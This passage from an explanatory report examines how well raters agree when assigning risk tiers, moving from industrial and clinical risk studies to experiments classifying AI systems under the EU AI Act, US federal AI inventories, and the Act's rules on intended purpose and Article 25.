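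Assigning tiers requires a cut-off, so the size of the risk estimate matters as well as the ranking. A good ranking is enough for a company that only wants to know what to fix first. Dutch planners draw a line around a new plant where a resident's annual risk of dying in an accident at the plant is one in a million. Five teams produced results for this line that could be compared, and their average distances from the plant ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. Three teams would place a house one kilometre away inside the zone, and two would place it outside.

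Every team found that the plant failed another Dutch test, which limits how many people an accident may kill. The limit was 10 deaths for accidents that happen once in 100,000 years, and the teams' estimates ran from 20 to 2,000. The coordinators had invented a dense population nearby, which pushed the plant well over the limit. Raters can disagree by a factor of 100 and still choose the same category if the case is far enough from the border.

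Asking each team how sure it was wouldn't have helped much. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the error ranges that single teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between teams. It is also hard to tell whether the people or the tools caused the differences when seven teams use seven sets of tools. In another European exercise on an ammonia site, the consultancy Technica planned to run the same software twice, first quickly with the default settings and then with data that staff had prepared more carefully, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Any gap between those two results would have to come from the analysts' choices.

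### Ratings with a matrix

Most people who assign risk levels have simpler tools and much less time than these teams. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo asked 44 analysts to rate six risks at an airbag factory, including noise, slipping and being hit by a forklift truck. The analysts all saw the same descriptions, pictures, videos and measurements. They rated each risk with four matrix methods, each with five risk levels.

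Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between the analysts ranged from 0 to 0.3, far below the minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Five months later, 39 of the analysts rated the same risks again, and their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.2 to 0.6. Experienced analysts did no better than inexperienced ones. The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that agreement was low, because there were only six risks and alpha can be low simply because the cases are too similar.

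Water engineers in Melbourne did not agree well either. Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019), in *Are We Objective?*, gave 77 water professionals seven fictional projects and asked them to score each one with their own organisation's risk matrix. The scores went up to 25, and the organisations sorted them into low, medium, high and extreme risk. For six of the seven projects, the range that should cover about 95% of scores stretched from low to extreme. Three of those six were routine jobs, such as building a new pumping station. For the seventh, replacing a pipe along a busy road, the range was low to high.

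In *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work about this study, co-host Drew Rae objects that each project description was only a couple of paragraphs long. The participants had to give one score to a whole project, which might involve digging, lifting heavy pipes and managing traffic, and they had to guess which precautions their organisation would take. Some of the variation in the scores probably comes from those guesses. Rae also thinks the participants were the right people to test, because they were the ones who used the matrix at work.

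Raters disagree about real cases too. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* reports two studies at a large European airline. In one, ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. In the other, the researchers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and found only four whom they could reliably use as experts. They concluded that experience and expertise differ, and that companies should train their staff in published methods of expert judgement.

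Information security has the same difficulty. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg (2018) asked 14 researchers at their own institute, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, to rate 23 threats to a fictional financial company. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the threats rather than from the raters or noise. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

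When the raters read ordinary prose descriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation for a single rater was 0.22 to 0.55 for severity and 0.04 to 0.23 for probability. The correlation for probability was low partly because 79% of the ratings were in the two lowest bands, which left little variation to agree on. Kappa can also be low for this reason when most systems belong in one tier.

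Carvalho and Melo's analysts also agreed more about severity than about likelihood. For some risks, more than 80% of their severity ratings matched, and Carvalho and Melo think this is because the method described those severity levels clearly. It may also be easier to imagine how a forklift truck would injure someone's leg than to estimate how often that will happen.

### Trained reviewers of clinical trials

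Medicine has a good test of whether a detailed questionnaire can get raters to agree. Before doctors combine the results of several clinical trials, reviewers judge how far flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. Many use RoB 2, a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It has 22 questions, such as whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting. Reviewers can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. Flowcharts turn their answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each of five areas and for the whole trial.

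In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers independently answered the questions for 20 trials, 440 questions in all. They were drawn from a pool of reviewers with graduate degrees in medicine, public health or related fields and experience with systematic reviews. Even after merging "yes" with "probably yes" and "no" with "probably no", kappa was only 0.40. Both reviewers used software in which a language model suggested answers. If they tended to accept the same suggestions, they may have agreed more than they would have on their own.

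That result is consistent with earlier research that Chintalapati and colleagues cite, in which experienced reviewers rated the five areas with a kappa of 0.45. The questionnaire makes it much easier to see where two reviewers disagree, but someone still has to decide what counts as "probably yes".

Long questionnaires also give reviewers more chances to differ. If two reviewers agree 90% of the time in each of the five areas, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five for about 59% of trials (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Some of the remaining trials will still get the same overall rating, but for different reasons. An AI law that makes a tier depend on several separate conditions could have the same problem.

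### Why raters disagree

Vague words caused some of the largest differences at the ammonia plant. Every team analysed the "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank, but some assumed that its entire contents would escape into the air at once. Others assumed that only the inner steel tank would break and the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid. One team took the phrase to mean damage to 40% of the roof. Depending on the team, a lethal concentration of ammonia would reach either 250 metres or almost five kilometres. The teams also understood "likely" differently, and several changed their categories from one project to the next.

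Missing facts had at least as large an effect, as the pipe lengths show. Raters usually make an assumption when they lack a fact, and their assumptions differ. It isn't clear whether missing facts raise or lower ratings. Rae suspects that some people give a high score to be safe when a description lacks detail. But in the Swedish study, the raters who felt less certain gave lower severity ratings to the threats they had read about in prose.

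Some of the facts that raters need are unknown to anyone. For a spill of refrigerated ammonia from a ship's tank onto water, the teams' assumptions about how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. The estimated distance that a lethal concentration would travel in calm weather was 65 metres in one analysis and 10 kilometres in two others. The teams were relying on different experiments and publications, so a better briefing wouldn't have helped.

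Raters with the same facts can also disagree because they care about different things. A water engineer who worries most about public anger will probably give a recycled drinking water project a higher score than a colleague who thinks mainly about illness. Long reflection doesn't reliably remove this difference, because people start from different beliefs about which harms matter. The hosts of the podcast The Safety of Work go further and question whether there is a common answer for raters to find. There may be none for a single score covering an entire water project, but their doubt is less convincing for the frequency of a pipe rupture, where estimates came much closer together once everyone considered the same pipe.

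Raters who nearly agree can also put a case in different tiers if it is near a border. In the Melbourne matrices, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 3 gave a score of 9, which was medium. If a second rater chose a consequence of 4, the score became 12, which was high. Chintalapati and colleagues likewise think their reviewers differed partly because each had a personal threshold for calling something a risk.

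These explanations don't account for everything. Carvalho and Melo's analysts rated the same material twice, five months apart, and many changed their ratings, though few can have changed their values much in that time. Part of the disagreement between any two people is therefore probably noise in each person's judgement.

### What has raised agreement

Giving everyone the same facts had the largest measured effect of any remedy in these studies. It cut the spread for the ten-inch pipe from 20,000-fold to 6-fold. It worked best where the missing facts were simple, such as a length or a number of hours, and badly where the teams still had to guess.

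Written rules have a more mixed record. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested them on the safety integrity levels of ISO 26262. These levels combine severity, exposure and controllability, and run from QM, which brings no special safety requirements, through A, B and C to D, the strictest. Twelve practitioners in three groups rated two possible failures of a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. They did this four times, and some changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they received tables that set the severity class by speeds and obstacle type, and the controllability class by factors such as braking power and distance.

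| Round | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2, no rules | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3, with rules | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4, with rules | Up to two steps apart | All A |

The first round with rules went no better than the rounds without them. All three groups gave a failure the same integrity level only in the last round, and even then they had different reasons. One group rated the severity of the unwanted braking a class higher than the others did, so it must have rated exposure or controllability lower to reach the same level.

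In some ways the rules reduced agreement. All three groups had given the collision the highest severity class in round 2, but two of them moved down a class once they had the tables. The groups also disagreed more about controllability for both failures. Khastgir and colleagues hadn't written rules for exposure, because they expected everyone to choose the top class, but for the collision the groups differed most on exposure.

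Khastgir and colleagues think the rules were too short. To save time, they had left out details such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side, and the participants filled the gaps with their own assumptions. They hope fuller rules will make the ratings agree more. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, since three groups could easily agree on one failure by chance. Two of the three groups still said the rules made the process more objective, which suggests that people's sense of objectivity is a poor guide to whether they agree.

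A clearer layout didn't help much either. In the Swedish study, every rater saw each threat twice, once in prose and once in a table with separate fields for things like the attacker, the weakness and the consequence. The tables didn't improve overall agreement, make the raters more certain or make the task easier. The three raters who considered themselves most expert seemed to agree more about severity with the tables, while the others seemed to do better with prose. That difference is worth testing in another study, but three experts are too few to justify redesigning a form yet.

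Evidence on how training affects agreement is limited. Khastgir and colleagues cite research on a system for classifying the human errors behind accidents. Training made the raters more reliable, but significant differences between them remained. The reviewers of clinical trials had a kappa of 0.40 even though they were well trained. The results for the airline's pilots and the airbag factory's analysts suggest that job experience does not replace training.

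In the car study, each rating was the consensus of four people who had discussed it for up to 25 minutes, and the groups still ended up as much as three levels apart. Many organisations settle disagreements by holding a meeting, but a different set of people might have reached a different answer. A meeting can also hide the disagreement from anyone who sees only the result.

Averaging independent ratings is more promising. In the Swedish study, the intraclass correlation for severity with prose descriptions rose from 0.22–0.55 for one rater to 0.79–0.94 for the average of all fourteen. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters if *r* is the reliability of one:

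reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the reliability of a single rater (r) is 0.35, which is plausible for severity, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.62, and the average of eight has 0.81. If r is 0.12, which is plausible for probability, it takes about thirty raters to reach 0.80, and few organisations could use that many for every system. Averaging also only reduces errors that differ from person to person, so if all the raters are missing the same fact, their average will be stable but wrong.

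### How far this applies to AI

Triage nurses rate risk when they decide how urgently a patient needs a doctor. They can examine the patient, ask questions and often find out within hours whether the patient got worse. People who rate AI systems often have only a written description, possibly from the company selling the system, and may never find out whether it harmed anyone. If a hiring tool rejects good applicants, even the employer may not notice. Good agreement among triage nurses would therefore be weak evidence that people rating AI systems can agree.

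The water engineers and the trial reviewers are closer matches to AI raters, since both worked from documents. Trial reviewers also rarely learn how biased a trial was, so they have little chance to improve through feedback. Both groups' results suggest that AI raters will often disagree about anything that depends on wording and thresholds, even with training and a detailed form.

Unlike companies, the raters in these experiments also had nothing to gain from a particular answer. Khastgir and colleagues note that the car industry always pushes for lower integrity levels because higher ones make development more expensive, and that this can make ratings inconsistent. An AI provider has a similar reason to prefer a lower tier. Averaging ratings from more of the provider's own staff won't remove an error that they all have the same reason to make.

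Raters at both the airbag factory and the Swedish institute agreed less on likelihood than on severity. AI raters may have an easier task in this respect, because they can apply the AI Act's list of high-risk uses without estimating likelihood. A company may still have to estimate it to claim the exemption or to apply its own scoring scheme.

The ammonia plant example also suggests an easy first step, which is to agree on the facts before anyone picks a tier. For a hiring tool, these would include how many people apply through it each year, whether it rejects anyone without a human looking at the application, and how the employer uses its scores. If two raters assume different answers without saying so, they are rating different systems, just as the engineers were rating different lengths of pipe.

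## How far raters agree about AI systems

Few studies have asked several people to assign the same AI system to a legal risk tier. The best evidence comes from a small experiment at Delft University of Technology, where agreement between raters was too low to support even tentative conclusions. Other researchers have studied where companies have trouble classifying systems, how well language models classify them, and how experts rate a chatbot's answers.

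### Sixteen raters and eight systems

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, to classify AI systems from short descriptions. Participants chose one of four tiers for each system, which were prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk.

Four of the systems were meant to be clear, because the draft AI Act itself covered them. These were a spam filter, a chatbot, a system that recognises patients' emotions, and one that identifies political protesters from a distance. The other four came from publications that discussed them as difficult cases:

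- a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push them to drive longer;
- a social robot that captures the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment;
- speech transcription software;
- a tool that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend.

Each person rated four of the eight systems using only the text of the draft. They then rated the other four using a decision tree, a chart of 20 questions whose answers lead to a tier. Hanif and colleagues rotated the systems so that each system got eight ratings by each method. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each group of raters.

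| Systems and raters | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Clear systems, all raters | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Clear, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Clear, no legal background | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Borderline systems, all raters | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Borderline, legal background | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Borderline, no legal background | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The tree seems to have improved agreement among people without legal training on the clear systems and reduced agreement in every other case. Hanif and colleagues suspect that the legally trained raters already had an intuitive sense of where a system belonged, and that the tree's questions made them disagree more. However, each alpha comes from only four systems, so a few different answers could have changed it a lot. Everyone also used the tree second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

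Accuracy on the clear systems rose from 66% to 72%. This sounds like a useful gain, but there were only 32 ratings by each method, so it means 23 correct answers instead of 21. The results for each tier in Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, show where the extra answers came from:

| Clear system | Expected tier | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
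|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Minimal | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Chatbot | Limited | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Emotion recognition for patients | High | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Identification of protesters | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Accuracy improved only in the two lower tiers, where mistakes matter least. With the tree, raters did slightly worse on the two systems that most needed regulating, and only three of eight recognised the high-risk one. A company deciding whether to use such a tool would miss this if it saw only a single accuracy figure.

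All 16 participants said the tree was helpful, and the car engineers who rated a driverless pod were similarly positive about their written rules. Neither the tree nor the rules reliably made raters agree.

### How one question split the raters

The robot for autistic children shows how a decision tree can create disagreement. Without the tree, most raters called the robot high-risk. They thought that telling people about the AI wouldn't be enough because the children were vulnerable, but that a ban would be wrong because the robot was there to help them.

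The tree's first question was whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights or the values of the EU. Raters who answered yes went on to questions about banned practices, and many classified the robot as prohibited because they saw autistic children as a vulnerable group that it might exploit. Raters who answered no skipped the high-risk tier and classified the robot as limited risk because it interacts with people. Raters had mostly agreed on high risk before, but now they were split between prohibited and limited risk.

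Raters also disagreed on the same question for the system involving patients' emotions. Nearly half thought that a system meant to help patients wouldn't seriously harm anyone's rights, so they followed the decision tree to a rating of limited risk.

The tree's design is partly at fault, because the Act has no such opening question. The Act lists banned practices and high-risk uses, and a system on the high-risk list belongs there even if the rater expects little harm. Because the tree started with a broad judgement about harm, some raters never reached the list. A factual question would probably have worked better, such as whether the robot infers the children's emotions, since emotion recognition is high-risk in most settings under the final text.

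Raters disagreed about the other borderline systems for reasons that a better first question wouldn't have resolved. Some thought a system that pushes tired drivers to continue violates human dignity and distorts behaviour, which would make it prohibited. Others thought it would benefit drivers and employers, and classed it as high-risk because it is a workplace tool. For the reoffending tool, raters disagreed about whether former offenders are among the vulnerable groups that the ban protects. For the transcription software, they disagreed mainly about whether it interacts with people and therefore needs a transparency notice.

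Personal values also had some influence. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited, and one included even the transcription software, believing that all AI poses significant risks to people. Others said the descriptions were too short. Without knowing what data a system used, what it produced and who was responsible for it, they had to make assumptions, as the engineers at the ammonia plant did.

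The experiment also used an outdated text, the Commission's 2021 proposal, which was the draft available in early 2023. The final Act has a longer and more detailed list of high-risk uses, plus the exemption in Article 6(3). More detail could help raters agree, but the exemption gives them several new conditions to disagree about, so it's hard to say whether they would agree more using the current text.

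People can agree fairly well about the Act's wording when they don't have to apply it to a system. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three kinds and reached a kappa of 0.69. Agreement was highest for duties to keep documents and lowest where the raters had to recognise risks specific to AI. The raters all worked from the same complete text, whereas someone classifying a product usually has to fill gaps in its description.

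### Companies that classify their own systems

An earlier review, *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), gives some idea of how often companies might face unclear cases. The German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems under drafts of the Act, using examples from a public library that covered ten business functions, from purchasing to human resources. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, and found that one system might be prohibited. The remaining 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%.

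The unclear cases were concentrated in a few areas. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, because the drafts listed employment as a high-risk area, and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk. But seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear, partly because it wasn't obvious whether a company that looks for money laundering and fraud, as the law requires, is enforcing the law on behalf of the state. Predictive maintenance software was also hard to classify. It warns that a machine is about to fail but often isn't part of the machine, so it may or may not be a safety component.

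These figures are mainly of historical interest because legislators have since rewritten the list of high-risk uses, added the exemption and tried to narrow the term "safety component". The 40% is the share of systems that appliedAI's method couldn't place, not a measure of disagreement, and the review left open whether different people would agree. European officials who discussed the unclear cases with appliedAI thought that most of them could fall into the lower tier. Some of these systems may have seemed less clear to companies than they would have to a regulator.

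In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied people using the final text. They built a web tool and tested it with 78 employees of a global company that has more than 100,000 staff. Eleven each used it on a real AI system from their work while researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone.

The tool was also a decision tree, but it avoided two weaknesses of the Delft version. Users selected which items applied from the Act's own lists of banned practices, product laws and high-risk uses, instead of answering a general question about harm. They could also classify a system as both high-risk and subject to transparency duties, as the Act does.

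Many of the users who were observed still had trouble at the very beginning, when deciding whether their product was an "AI system", a term on which the Commission has since published guidelines. They also had trouble deciding what counts as direct interaction with a person and what counts as a "safety component", partly because the EU's machinery rules define "safety component" differently.

The hardest question was about product safety law. To answer it, users had to know whether any of 20 EU laws covered their product and, if so, whether that law required an outside body to assess it. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 said they had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one. Few engineers or product managers are likely to know the answer, and they couldn't find it by reading the AI Act more carefully.

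Several users misunderstood the tool's question about prohibited practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system, but the question was about its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues saw this lead to wrong classifications. Users were more confident when their system had a clear purpose, and struggled when it had many functions or was still in development.

Users most often turned to the tool's definitions and its examples of classified systems for help. The Act's own wording was the least useful kind of help. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet in the survey afterwards respondents rated access to an expert above every other kind of help. This is probably because most people didn't need an expert, but those who did had no good substitute. Only half of the observed users who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool by themselves.

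The study can't show how often users were right or how often two of them would have agreed. Most users classified their own system, so there were no second classifications to compare, and Schnitzer and colleagues didn't report how many answers were correct. They conclude that the help made classifications more consistent, but their evidence is about users' confidence and clicks. The Delft experiment gives good reason for caution, since its participants all liked a tool even though they disagreed more about the borderline systems with it.

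### Language models as classifiers

A company could also ask a language model which tier its system belongs in. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 339 short scenarios. A small model, Mistral Small 3.2, chose one of four tiers after receiving passages from the Act that a search program had selected as relevant.

The table shows recall and precision for each tier. Recall is the share of a tier's scenarios that the model placed in that tier, and precision is the share of the model's answers for that tier that matched the benchmark's label.

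| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The model did well on the top two tiers, though it missed about ten of the 86 high-risk scenarios. Its main weakness was the minimal tier, where it missed about 70 of 99 scenarios. It probably labelled most of these "limited", an answer it gave wrongly about 70 times. A company that relied on it would often add transparency notices that the law doesn't require. Davvetas and colleagues present the test as a demonstration of their benchmark, and stronger models would probably score higher.

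The labels are a bigger problem than the choice of model. Davvetas and colleagues instructed another language model to write scenarios for a particular tier, using rules they had drawn from the Act, and treated that tier as the correct answer instead of having a lawyer classify each scenario. They required clear violations in the prohibited scenarios, so most of these should be easy to classify. A high score therefore shows mainly that one model can identify the tier another was instructed to write for.

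Agreement with such labels shows almost nothing in borderline cases. One scenario, a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, is labelled high-risk, but Davvetas and colleagues admit that it could also count as prohibited. A model that answers "prohibited" is marked wrong, although a good lawyer might give the same answer. Hanif and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring accuracy only on their clear systems. Their reference list gave two possible tiers for two of the borderline ones.

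The labels for limited risk are questionable even in ordinary cases. The benchmark bases that tier partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems, and it allows each scenario only one tier. Some of the model's apparent mistakes in the lower tiers may come from this definition. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to check the scenarios. It would be most useful to have several experts label them independently and to publish every answer, because a single correct label makes no sense for scenarios on which the experts disagree.

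Questions about the law may be a fairer test than invented scenarios, because many of the answers are settled by the legal text. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a benchmark of such questions. One of the hard ones is about a contractor that licenses an AI system, trains it further on local data and launches it under its own brand. The assistant has to find the articles that determine whether the system is high-risk and whether the contractor has become its provider. But such a benchmark goes out of date quickly. This one follows the law as of 1 May 2026, so an assistant could get full marks without knowing about the prohibitions that legislators added in July.

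### Experts who rate a chatbot's answers

A mental health chatbot's risk tier may depend partly on someone's judgment of how harmful its answers could be. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages written as if by people in distress. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, each with written descriptions of the scores.

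The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was only 0.27 across all the scales, and lower for the severity of potential harm (0.19) and its likelihood (0.16). Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure to 0.53. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists overall and 21 for the likelihood of harm.

The agreement figures for harm may be low partly because the scores were bunched together, as the probability ratings were in the Swedish study of security threats. One psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales.

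The psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the most dangerous subjects. Scores for answers that might support suicidal thoughts differed from the average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, because the safety rules for suicide are clearer. The gap is fairly small on a five-point scale, and the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

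Interviews showed that the psychiatrists were often applying different standards. They agreed least (0.09) on whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

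Jafari and colleagues see this disagreement as a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove, and they warn that an average of the scores may match no psychiatrist's view. The warning is fair for anyone who wants to train a model on the scores, but this is less of a problem for a tier scheme, because the people who write the rules can decide whether to require an explicit reminder. Raters could then agree on whether an answer contains one, even if some think the rule is wrong. Writing such a rule for how likely an answer is to cause harm would be much harder.

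The psychiatrists rated individual answers and did not classify a system. A chatbot's tier depends on many answers, and also on who uses it and for what. The study is still relevant to a provider that asks experts whether its chatbot's answers are safe, since a different panel of three could easily reach a different conclusion.

### Labels in US government inventories

Public inventories show how organisations assign risk tiers in practice. US federal agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses and label the "high-impact" ones, a category from a memo by OMB, the White House budget office. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), a use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Some uses, such as those in law enforcement, are presumed high-impact, but an agency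 can decide that a particular one isn't.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that compiles the agencies' lists, counts 3,611 systems at 41 agencies, of which 445 are labelled high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those 445, nearly half, according to GovExec (2026). The department's high-impact uses include a voice bot for call centres and a tool that summarises clinical data. Across the government, some chatbots and summarising tools are labelled high-impact and others are not.

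This difference may reflect the department's work rather than inconsistent rating. The department runs hospitals, and a bad summary of a patient's records can do much more damage than a bad summary of a meeting. The agencies do seem to approach the task differently, and FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found wide variation in their plans for high-impact uses. But no published comparison appears to match similar systems at different agencies and check whether the systems do the same job, so the counts can't show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

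Comparing years is also difficult. MeriTalk reported that agencies had labelled 227 uses in the 2024 inventory as affecting rights or safety, the categories that came before "high-impact". That was about 13% of the roughly 1,700 uses listed, compared with 12% in the strict tier of the later inventory. The similar shares don't show that the labels were stable, because the definition had changed and upgrades could have cancelled out downgrades. The older inventories weren't very reliable either, and GAO, Congress's auditor, told 15 agencies to correct or complete theirs.

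Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers check a person's face or fingerprints against government records, allows a partial comparison. Two units of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use the app, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, and both labelled it high-impact. They may not have decided independently, though, since ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* refers readers to the other unit's entry for details of the underlying models.

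The department's other labels show how much a classification can depend on the interpretation of "principal basis". In January 2026, the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it had determined were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that the tool only produces addresses and that these aren't a principal basis for any decision. Another rater might reasonably consider an address important to a decision about whom to visit. The AI Act's exemption raises a similar difficulty, because it depends on whether a system materially influences a decision.

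Six months later, the department changed some of its labels. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes two downgrades and one upgrade:

| Use | Change | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consular Consolidated Database, used in screening visa applications | Down from high-impact | It works as a search tool, and its results aren't a principal basis for decisions |
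| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Down from high-impact | None |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Up to high-impact | None |

These labels changed in a real tier scheme, but it is hard to tell whether any of them changed because the risk did. The reason given for changing the visa database's label describes what the tool does but not whether that had changed since January, so the first label may have been a mistake. For the traveller identity system, the department also deleted the risk management details it had published earlier, which left outsiders with even less to check the new label against.

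## Whether the tier holds when the use or setting changes

Some labels change because of a real change in what a system does or where people use it. The AI Act has fairly good rules, at least on paper, for a new use, but very few for an existing use in a new setting.

### Intended purpose, actual use and misuse

A system's tier under the Act depends mainly on its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence of that intention is what the provider supplies, including instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. A sales pitch can therefore change a system's tier. If a company sells a meeting-summary tool and its sales staff show customers how well it shortlists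 job applicants, recruitment is arguably part of the intended purpose, even if the manual never mentions it.

Actual use, meaning what customers do with the system, can drift from the intended purpose without the provider hearing about it. Some of this drift is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The term doesn't imply bad faith. A recruiter who pastes fifty CVs into the meeting tool to save time is misusing it in this sense.

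Foreseeable misuse doesn't put a system in the high-risk tier, although the ban on "nudification" apps can depend on foreseeable output. If a system is already high-risk for another reason, Article 9 requires its provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse along with those of normal use. Providers of systems outside the tier, such as the meeting tool, have no such duty, even though they have had to think least about their products' risks.

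There is a decent reason not to base the tier on foreseeable misuse. A provider controls what it advertises but not how every customer uses the product, and people could misuse almost any general tool for something on the high-risk list. Under such a rule, translation software might be classified as high-risk.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission wanted more time to take in stakeholders' feedback. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 and held a consultation on them until 23 July.

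The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still labels the guidelines a draft, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. That version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from it, so a provider that disagrees will need good written reasons.

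The passage on systems sold for almost any use could affect the most products. If a provider presents a system as useful across many functions and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. The system would then be high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

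The draft defines foreseeable misuse as outside a product's intended purpose, but it also treats foreseeability as one reason to count unmentioned uses as part of that purpose. These rules fit together awkwardly, but they are compatible if a use counts as misuse only when the provider has ruled it out. That reading seems sensible, because otherwise a provider could stay out of the high-risk tier by saying as little as possible about what its product is for.

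The draft makes the tier depend heavily on how the provider writes its documents. Two companies could sell the same chatbot, one with a careful list of excluded uses and the other with the slogan "for all your office work", and only the second chatbot would be high-risk. If the first company also blocks requests to rank job applicants, its product is probably safer. If it has only added a paragraph to every document, customers may use both products in the same way. The draft asks for consistent wording but doesn't require a technical block.

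### Who takes on the duties after a new use

Article 25 deals with customers who go beyond the stated purpose. As the European Commission summarises it, a deployer, importer or other third party can take on the provider's duties in three ways:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it modifies the intended purpose of a system outside the tier, so that the system becomes high-risk.

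An exclusion can therefore move duties from the chatbot's provider to the buyer. If the provider hasn't excluded recruitment, the chatbot is high-risk from the start and the provider owes the duties. If the provider has excluded it, an employer that turns the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then needs a risk management system and technical documentation for software it didn't build and may be unable to inspect.

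Under Article 25(2) of the Act's original 2024 text, the first provider has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. This duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the first provider out of the high-risk tier can therefore also leave the buyer without the documents it needs.

What counts as modifying a purpose is also unclear. An employer that connects the chatbot to its applicant database and tells every recruiter to use it has plainly done so. It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes in some CVs has, because the software is unchanged. An employer could even argue that only the provider can modify the intended purpose, because it is defined as the purpose the provider states. That argument should fail, because the third rule would then cover almost nothing, but the Commission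 is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### How minor a task has to be

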